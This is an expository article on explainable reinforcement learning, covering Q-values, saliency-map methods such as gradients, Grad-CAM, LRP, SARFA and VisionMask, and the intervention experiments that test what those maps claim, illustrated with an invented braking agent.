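# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with retrieved training cases, saliency maps and Q-value plots

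## What there is to explain in a reinforcement learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to tune language models to people's preferences. Most of the well-known agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell why an agent made a choice by reading the network's weights. The field that studies this problem is called explainable reinforcement learning. It is now large, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Three kinds of explanation recur in the field. Saliency maps are heat maps over the agent's input that show how much each region affects its choice. Q-value plots show how much future reward the agent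 predicts for each available action. Case-based explanations show recorded experiences to explain why the agent chose an action.

### From rewards to Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Those probabilities don't depend on anything earlier than the present state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and it can specify either a single action or a probability for each action. A transition is a record of the state, action, reward and next state at one time step, and the training log is the set of transitions from which the agent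 learned. A rollout is a run of the trained agent in its environment with no further learning.

The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the return. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, gives several reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that the return stays finite even if the task never ends.

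The Q-value applies this idea to a single choice:

Q(s, a) = the expected return if the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows its policy from then on.

The agent cannot look this number up. It has to estimate it from experience, and the Q-values inside a trained agent are estimates that may be wrong. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects the estimate after each transition from s to a next state s′ with reward r:

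Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 0, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 5 more than the current estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 4.5. The value of 10 was itself an estimate, built up from other transitions. The effect of a reward therefore spreads backwards through the states one step at a time, and a single Q-value can depend on experiences that look nothing like the state it belongs to.

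### Agents whose values are not their policy

In some agents, the Q-values determine the action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the last four frames of a video game as input and outputs one Q-value for each available action. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a DQN's outputs show which action it prefers. During training, the agent also acted at random, at first always and later on one step in ten, to discover actions it would otherwise have missed. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all their games. Those agents' Q-values therefore estimate a discounted tally of gains and losses rather than points in the game.

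Actor-critic agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected. The critic needs only one value per state to estimate the expected outcome, so a PPO agent has no Q-values for individual actions that a person could read off.

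Soft actor-critic (SAC), described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, has a critic network that learns Q-values and an actor network that chooses actions. Training moves the actor towards actions with high Q-values, but the two networks need not agree exactly. SAC's "soft" Q-values also include a bonus for acting unpredictably in later steps, which keeps the agent exploring, so a soft Q-value of 7 does not mean that the expected reward is 7 units.

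### An invented braking agent

The small agent below is invented. Nobody trained it, and its numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy. It controls a vehicle that is approaching an obstacle. Its state consists of the distance to the obstacle, d, and the speed, v, in arbitrary units, and it can either coast or brake. Its Q-values are:

Q(coast) = 10 + 0.5d − 2v

Q(brake) = 12 − v

Like a DQN, the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value. At d = 8 and v = 5, the Q-value is 10 + 4 − 10 = 4 for coasting and 12 − 5 = 7 for braking, so the agent brakes. The Q-value margin is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of a named alternative, so braking has a margin of 3 over coasting.

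Its training log holds four experiences, with the outcome standing in for the rewards and later states:

| Experience | Distance d | Speed v | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 5 | coast | collision |
| B | 7 | 5.5 | brake | safe stop |
| C | 20 | 5 | coast | safe |
| D | 8 | 1 | coast | safe |

In experience A, the agent coasted where its current formulas would make it brake. Real logs contain many such entries because they include random exploration and actions from earlier, worse versions of the policy.

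### Why a decision is harder to explain than an image label

An image classifier learns from pictures labelled with the right answer. If it labels a horse correctly but an explanation shows that it relied on a watermark in the corner, the fault is obvious. (Bekkemoen cites a real classifier that could use a watermark in this way.) The braking agent has no labelled correct actions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the lack of such labels as a reason why explanations of reinforcement learning agents are hard to evaluate. Whether braking at d = 8 and v = 5 is right depends on the reward function and on what the agent does afterwards. If the reward function penalised lateness severely enough, coasting for one more step and then braking hard might be better.

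That dependence on later behaviour also makes explanation difficult. Mnih and colleagues note that an action can precede the reward it leads to by thousands of time steps. An agent may give up reward now for a better position later, and an explanation based only on the present input will miss that reason. Bekkemoen's main argument for developing new methods is that techniques from image classification can show the immediate reasons for an action, but a person also needs to understand its short-term and long-term consequences and the objective behind it.

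A reinforcement learning agent usually gathers its own training data, whereas a classifier's pictures exist before training starts. What the agent gathers depends on its current behaviour. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that favours moving left. Its next training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side, and if it switches to favouring the right, they will come mostly from the right. An experience may therefore be rare in the data because the agent learned early to avoid it.

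The log may also be incomplete. The DQN agents sampled their updates from a replay buffer, which held the log's most recent million frames and overwrote older ones. PPO gathers new data with the current policy for each round of updates, so unless engineers save the old batches, the experience behind a habit may be gone by the time anyone asks about it. In offline reinforcement learning, however, the whole log is available to search. As Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) explain in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that other policies collected, which suits fields such as healthcare where trial and error is dangerous.

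### Four questions in one "why"

Bekkemoen lists six things people ask about an agent: how it works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how to get it to act differently. Even the plain "why did it brake?" is ambiguous. It can stand for any of these:

- What in the input mattered? The answer might be the distance, the speed or some combination of the two. Saliency maps address this.
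- What return does the agent expect? For the braking agent the answer is 7 if it brakes and 4 if it coasts. A Q-value plot displays such numbers, often over a whole episode.
- What will probably happen next? A return of 7 does not reveal whether the vehicle stops well short of the obstacle or just in front of it. A recording of what followed in a similar state can give some idea.
- Which experience taught it this? Here the person wants a cause in the agent's training. The influence of an experience is how much a decision or value would change if someone removed that experience from the log or altered it.

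The last two questions are easy to confuse because a recorded case can serve as an answer to either. In experience B, the vehicle braked at a distance and speed similar to the present ones and stopped safely. This resemblance makes B a reasonable hint about what comes next, but it is no evidence that B is the reason the agent brakes. Establishing that would require finding out what the agent would have learned without B. Because Q-learning spreads values backward, a quite dissimilar experience could have contributed more to the decision to brake.

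Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations of reinforcement learning agents. Cheng and colleagues sort them by whether they identify input features, critical moments in an episode, influential training data, or a readable structure in the policy itself. Saulières found no agreed scheme among a dozen earlier surveys and proposed another, which first divides explanations by whether they cover a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. Towers and colleagues use a simpler distinction between explanations of the agent's next action and explanations of its future. Of these distinctions, the last matters most to a user, because someone who knows which pixels led to a left turn may still not know where the agent is going.

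### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation covers one decision, such as braking at d = 8 and v = 5. A global explanation describes the agent's overall behaviour. For the braking agent, a global explanation fits on one line, because rearranging the two formulas shows that it brakes whenever d is less than 4 + 2v. Nobody can write such a line for a network that reads video frames, so people often infer its overall behaviour from many local explanations. How well that works depends on which decisions they look at.

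Explanations also differ in when they enter the process. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, makes the usual distinction between post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied after training, and intrinsically interpretable agents, which have a form that people can follow from the start, such as a decision tree or a short program. Bekkemoen uses the terms differently. He calls the second kind "interpretable agents" and reserves "intrinsic explainability" for agents that their designers modified before training to yield explanations, for instance by building in an attention mechanism that weights parts of the input.

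Readable policies are attractive because, as Bekkemoen observes, the explanation is the policy itself and is therefore faithful to it. But as tasks become harder, decision trees grow too deep to follow and rule lists too long. These designs have mostly worked where the state is a handful of meaningful quantities, and they are much less suited to raw pixels. A policy also only maps the current state to an action, so a person can inspect all of it without learning what the action will lead to or which experience produced it. The braking agent's formulas likewise contain nothing about the collision in experience A, although they determine which parts of the input matter and the agent's expected return.

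### Faithful and convincing explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determines the agent's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The distinction owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language processing. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

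An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. People's ratings of faithfulness are not good evidence of it either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

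Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same suspicion to designs described as interpretable, a claim they think still needs checking. This need not contradict Bekkemoen's remark about readable policies, because the two are discussing somewhat different things. When a decision tree picks the actions, there is no hidden process for it to misrepresent. Jacovi and Goldberg give attention as an example of a design that failed to be as interpretable as promised. An attention map shows one component of a larger network, and the rest of the network can use the information in ways the map does not show.

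Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the system. A common test, which Cheng and colleagues describe, removes whatever the explanation ranks as important and measures how much the agent's performance drops. Tests with people are still necessary, because a faithful explanation has little practical value if nobody can use it. These tests should measure what people can do with an explanation, because in the experiment by Towers and colleagues, participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how accurately they could identify the agent's goal.

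Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. Faithfulness has not become much easier to measure since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating it as an open problem, because researchers have only indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next. The braking agent avoids this difficulty because it is a toy whose entire decision process is two formulas, so anyone can check an explanation of its choice with a line of arithmetic.

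## How saliency maps are computed for an agent

The first step in making a saliency map is to choose which of the agent's outputs it will explain. For a DQN, this might be the Q-value of the chosen action, and for an actor-critic agent, it might be the policy or the critic's value. Some methods then work backwards through the network from that output to the pixels, while others alter the image and run the agent again to see how the output changes.

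Saulières found 32 papers on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents in a search that ended in 2024. Fifteen used attention mechanisms, ten altered the input and seven used gradients. Altering the input and using gradients both work on an agent that has already been trained. An attention mechanism usually has to be trained along with the agent, so it can't explain an agent trained without one, as Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*.

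### Gradients

The simplest method asks how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel, and the table of gradients for all pixels and outputs is the Jacobian. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the method as replacing the network with a linear approximation around the current state s₀:

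Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Here s is the list of pixel values and w holds one weight per pixel. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, is salient. One backward pass through the network produces all the weights, so the method takes little compute.

The braking agent's formulas are already linear. Subtracting the coasting formula from the braking formula gives the margin of braking over coasting as 2 + v − 0.5d, so the gradient is 1 for speed and −0.5 for distance. By this measure, speed matters twice as much. But the comparison depends on the units chosen for speed and distance, a problem that doesn't arise with pixels because they share a unit. If the designers had recorded distance in units twice as long, its gradient would have been −1 and the two inputs would have mattered equally.

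Gradient maps of Atari agents are often too noisy to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) suggests this is because a gradient describes the tiny pixel change that would move the output most, and that change tends to produce an image unlike anything in the game. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compares several gradient variants on agents for Breakout and Seaquest and finds plain gradients poorly suited to debugging. The best maps came from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network.

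Researchers still compute saliency maps from gradients, sometimes to train an agent rather than to explain it. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the image, keeps only the top-ranked pixels, and uses them during training to focus the agent's image encoder on those regions.

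### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM follows the gradient only part of the way back. The convolutional layers of an image-processing network produce feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the chosen action's output y with respect to every cell of a feature map Aᵏ and averages over the map's Z cells to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps:

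αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

saliency = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only regions that count in favour of the action remain. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Averaging suppresses noise but can also lose features. Rosynski and colleagues found that in Seaquest, a submarine game, Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen bar or the divers the agent had collected.

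Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. It divides the output among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The relevance of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ

where qᵢⱼ measures how much neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

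The "alpha-beta" rule weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the total is preserved if α − β = 1. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied LRP to Atari agents. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use it as their main method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For Atari, they set α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. They chose LRP because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it takes less computation than altering the image many times.

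### Blurring a region or masking an object

Perturbation methods don't need to look inside the network. They change part of the input, run the agent again and compare the outputs. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the current frame:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M is strongest at the chosen location and fades to zero around it, so the perturbed frame differs from the original only near that point. Blurring the ball in Pong gives the agent less information about the ball's position without adding a new object to the screen. Earlier methods covered regions with grey squares, which add edges and colours that the network may react to.

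The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the policy's output:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

π stands for the numbers that the policy network produces just before it converts them into probabilities, one for each action. The formula squares the change for each action and adds the squares up. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a region counted for or against an action. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 altered frames for one map of an 80-by-80 image.

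Replacing π with the critic's value V gives a second map, which often highlights different things from the first. In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked an alien as the agent started to aim at it, while the critic's map marked it later, when the agent had fired and a reward was near.

Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects instead. Their program found the objects in a frame of Ms. Pac-Man by matching them against stored templates, and painted over each one in turn with the background colour. The object's score is

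w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

This score keeps its sign, so w is positive for a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected return, and negative for a "bad" one. Because the map shows whole objects, such as ghosts and pellets, instead of scattered pixels, people can name what it highlights. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the same technique and notes that it needs more computation as the number of objects grows. Someone must also decide beforehand what counts as an object.

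### The braking agent's saliency

The braking agent has only two inputs, so perturbing it means replacing one number. At d = 8 and v = 5, it brakes with a margin of 3. Three replacements give these results:

| Replacement | Q(brake) | Q(coast) | Margin of braking over coasting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 3 | brake |
| Distance 8 → 12 | 7 | 6 | 1 | brake |
| Speed 5 → 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | brake |
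| Distance 8 → 20 | 7 | 10 | −3 | coast |

Replacing the distance with 12 or the speed with 3 changes the margin by 2, so the two inputs look equally important. Replacing the distance with 20 changes the margin by 6 and flips the action. The agent and the decision are the same in both cases, so a saliency score depends on the replacement value. No value of d stands for "no distance". Blurs, grey squares and background colours are replacement values too, and an explanation that doesn't report them leaves out one of the two inputs it compares.

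A feature's score also depends on which output is measured. Distance has no importance for Q(brake) alone, because d doesn't appear in that formula, but it can still change the decision by changing the Q-value of coasting. Applied to braking, Iyer and colleagues' formula would give distance a score of 0 and speed a score of 7 − 9 = −2. Speed would appear as a "bad" feature, which is true of the expected return but misleading about the choice. Going faster lowers the value of braking, but it lowers the value of coasting by twice as much, so it is a reason to brake.

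Greydanus and colleagues square the changes in all outputs, which causes a different distortion. If we treat the two Q-values as the policy's outputs, replacing the distance with 12 gives a score of ½(0² + 2²) = 2, and replacing the speed with 3 gives ½(2² + 4²) = 10. Speed is scored as five times as salient, although the two replacements have the same effect on the margin. Its score is higher because a lower speed improves the agent's prospects whichever action it takes.

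Computing separate saliency maps for a network's outputs can help find faults in an agent. Rosynski and colleagues built an agent whose network had one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action over the rest. The agent was scoring more than 3,000 points, with no sign of a fault in the score. Separate maps for the two streams showed that only the advantage stream had learned properly, and the researchers traced the problem to two programming errors.

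### SARFA: effects specific to the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a perturbation score meant to isolate the chosen action. In one of its chess examples, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The white queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the earlier formulas mark it as salient. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the value of the move played, so a formula that adds up changes over the whole policy also marks the pawn as salient.

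Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each problem. The specificity term turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures how much the chosen action â loses when the state s becomes the perturbed state s′:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If a perturbation raises or lowers every Q-value equally, as removing the queen roughly does, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

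The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and calculates the shares of the remaining actions before and after the perturbation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, compares the two sets of shares, and K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low:

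S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The braking agent has only one action besides braking, so K is always 1. Replacing the distance with 12 or the speed with 3 reduces the share of braking from 0.953 to 0.731, which gives a SARFA score of 0.36 in both cases. The two inputs therefore tie under SARFA, as they do under the margin. Replacing the distance with 20 gives a score of 0.95, so the score still depends on the replacement value.

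The exponentials also make the score sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would be too, and the agent would act as before. But the share of braking would stay close to 1 after either of the smaller replacements, and their scores would fall from 0.36 to below 0.0001.

The relevance term is debatable because it lowers the score of any feature that matters by making a rival action better or worse. Distance matters to the braking agent in this way. If the agent could also steer, and steering had a fixed Q-value of 4, replacing the distance with 20 would score 0.71, compared with 0.93 if K had stayed at 1. Distance is a large part of the answer to "why brake instead of coasting?", so the lower score is suited to a narrower question.

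### VisionMask: a learned mask for each action

All these perturbation methods alter one place at a time, so they miss the joint effect of several features. For example, an agent might brake if it sees either an obstacle or a warning sign. If only the obstacle is blurred, the sign still makes it brake, and vice versa. Both therefore score near zero, although the agent would not brake if both were blurred. Zuo and colleagues make this objection to the methods of Greydanus and Puri. As a result, the agent may not choose the same action when it sees only the regions the map highlights.

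Their method, VisionMask, trains a second neural network to draw the map. Given a frame s, this network outputs one mask mᵢ for every available action i, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask and its complement then produce two versions of the frame, where r is a replacement image:

kept = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

removed = s ⊙ (1 − mᵢ) + r ⊙ mᵢ

The first version preserves what the mask highlights and the second preserves everything else. The agent, whose own weights stay fixed, processes both. Training adjusts the mask network to satisfy several requirements:

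- Shown only the region in the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action.
- The agent's output for the chosen action should be higher under that action's mask than under the masks for other actions.
- Shown only what lies outside a mask, the agent should have no preference among its actions.
- The mask should be small. Otherwise, the network could meet the other requirements by keeping the whole frame.

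The third requirement encourages the mask to cover both the obstacle and the sign. If it covered only the obstacle, the sign would remain visible in the second version, the agent would still brake, and training would penalise the mask. The masks for the other actions show what in the frame would have supported a different choice. Zuo and colleagues want those masks to be able to shrink to nothing when no such support exists. The area formula they print doesn't quite allow this, because it penalises masks that are smaller than a target size as well as those that are larger.

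VisionMask was tested on agents for six environments. The table shows the percentage of times the agent chose its original action when it saw only the parts of the input that the map kept. "Blur" is the method of Greydanus and colleagues.

| Environment | Blur | SARFA | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 16.9 | 16.9 | 95.9 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 99.6 |
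| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

The gap is very large in the first four games, but the comparison favours VisionMask, which trains on almost exactly this task. The other two methods were not designed to produce a picture the agent could play from. Explainer, an earlier method that also learns masks, is a fairer comparison. It scored between 84.2 and 97.6 per cent, and VisionMask beat it in every game, usually by a few points. VisionMask also did best on two measures that add or remove pixels in order of saliency and track the probability of the chosen action, except on the removal measure in Super Mario Bros. Some of the wins were by a fraction of a point.

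A learned mask still requires choosing a replacement value for the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros., filling the hidden areas with the background colour gave the best result when adding pixels (67.5, against 51.7 for black), but black gave the best result when removing them (16.8, against 20.4, where lower is better). Zuo and colleagues chose a background for each environment, such as an empty sea with an empty oxygen bar for Seaquest. Each agent also needs its own VisionMask, a neural network trained on thousands of recorded frames, which could give wrong explanations for unfamiliar frames.

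### The hint-pixel experiment

An experiment by Greydanus and colleagues clearly illustrates what a saliency map can reveal. They trained agents to imitate an expert agent at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For one group, the brightness of these pixels encoded the expert's most probable action, so an agent could do well by reading the action from them. A control group saw random values there and had to learn from the game itself.

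Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents were scoring at or above human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps of the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels and, in some frames, the ball as well. The control agents' maps highlighted parts of the game.

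The result is convincing because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was. A high score would never have exposed it. But the setup also suited the method, because the hints sat in a fixed place outside the play area, where nothing else was useful to the agent. If the shortcut had been the exact shade of the ball, the saliency map would have shown a bright spot on the ball whether the agent used the shade or tracked the ball's position.

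### Location without a reason

That difficulty applies to every map, because a map shows where the relevant input is and the viewer has to infer how the agent uses it. If the braking agent's margin rose with distance instead of falling, replacing 8 with 12 would still change the margin by 2. An unsigned map would therefore look the same for an agent that brakes near obstacles and one that brakes far from them.

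Viewers tend to explain an agent's behaviour with reasons that the saliency map doesn't show. When the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues prepared its winning shot, its map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by playing a memorised series of moves. This may be right, but the map alone can't confirm it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that explanations derived from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable.

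A map also covers only a single moment. Greydanus and colleagues used agents with a memory of earlier frames, but the blur formula changes only the current one. To examine the memory, they shrank its contents by 1 per cent at each time step and measured the effect on the policy. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, though they warned that the policy might simply be more sensitive to any disturbance at that point.

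Beylier and colleagues add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over 50 frames, and repeat this throughout training. In Breakout, DQN and a related agent ended up with about 60 per cent of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for PPO and another actor-critic agent. These averages are easier to compare than selected heat maps, but someone has to label the objects first. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that such labels can obscure relations such as distances and velocities, the only two things the braking agent responds to.

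## Testing what saliency maps claim

Researchers who publish a saliency map usually add a claim about what the agent is doing, such as that it is aiming at a gap in a wall. The map shows only a location, so the claim has to be tested separately. Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers had done this. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims. All 46 treated the salient area as the thing the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

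One of the three relied on extra maps from more runs of the game. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who changed the game image. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent went past the pellet and kept making its old moves.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever show that the agent had not misunderstood. They recommend putting every claim in the same form:

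{concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the braking agent, the claim could be that distance is salient because the agent has learned that a near obstacle makes coasting worse, so it brakes when the obstacle is close. A few trials could prove this false. At a speed of 5, the agent should brake at any distance below 14 and coast at any distance above it.

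### Changing the game instead of the picture

Saliency methods alter pixels after the game has drawn them. If a researcher blurs the ball in Breakout, the ball's position in the game stays the same, but the agent gets an image that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. They contrast it with changes to the game state, the positions and numbers from which the game draws each frame. Some of these changes, such as mirroring the whole scene, can preserve the concept under test. Others can accidentally disturb it, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player also changes its relation to everything else in the scene.

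They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the whole game state. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and computed gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps for the altered games.

In Breakout, a player who opens a tunnel at one side of the wall can send the ball through it and clear the bricks from behind. People often cite this tunnel as evidence that agents learn strategies, and saliency maps do highlight it. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and steered the ball towards it. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves.

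When the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left, the saliency on the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it strengthened. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. Neither did mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together, which preserves their relative positions. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, even though the two had appeared together in ordinary play.

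The architecture may explain this. The convolutional layers of these networks detect the same patterns everywhere in the image, but the next layer has separate weights for each position. The network therefore need not respond to a gap on the left as it does to one on the right, and an agent that usually opens the wall in one place gets little practice with gaps elsewhere.

Given this result, the saliency map is not evidence that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, though the agent may still exploit a gap in one familiar place. The experiment compared saliency, not the path of the ball, so it is weaker evidence about whether the agent would still send the ball into a tunnel that had moved.

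**The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its usual route. The experimenters tried four changes to the display:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

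All four changes to the score reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the agent did depend on the score in some way. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in normal play, so the problem was not visible in the maps. For object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table of p-values shows only one that is insignificant.

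In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient to the experimenters, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close enemies. But over 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

The blur maps in the paper's appendix illustrate the danger better. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, a clear effect remained for only one of the five, and it was small. Someone with only the recorded games would have had statistical support for claiming that closeness makes enemies more salient, which the experiment mostly failed to confirm.

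### A shortcut in Pong

An agent can rely on a shortcut even when its saliency maps look sensible, and changing the game can expose this. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied Pong agents with high scores and plausible saliency maps. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The opponent constantly follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good substitute for the height of the ball.

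Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, note that saliency maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would hope. The agents also did worse in another version of the test, where the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the agent. This version is more convincing because every object on the screen looks familiar, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the worse performance.

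Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea to 15 games, choosing changes that mostly made the game easier. Human players improved in 13 games, but IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10.

### Randomising the network

There is a gap in the approach of Atrey and colleagues, as Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. If a hypothesis fails, the map may have been wrong about the agent, or the viewer may have misread an accurate map. Their own tests need no viewer. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game:

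- Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers small squares with a solid colour and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value
- the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action
- RISE, which averages the agent's output over many random masks
- LIME, which hides combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a saliency map reflects what the agent learned, it should change a great deal. A map that stays the same mostly reflects the image. Adebayo and colleagues had devised this test for image classifiers.

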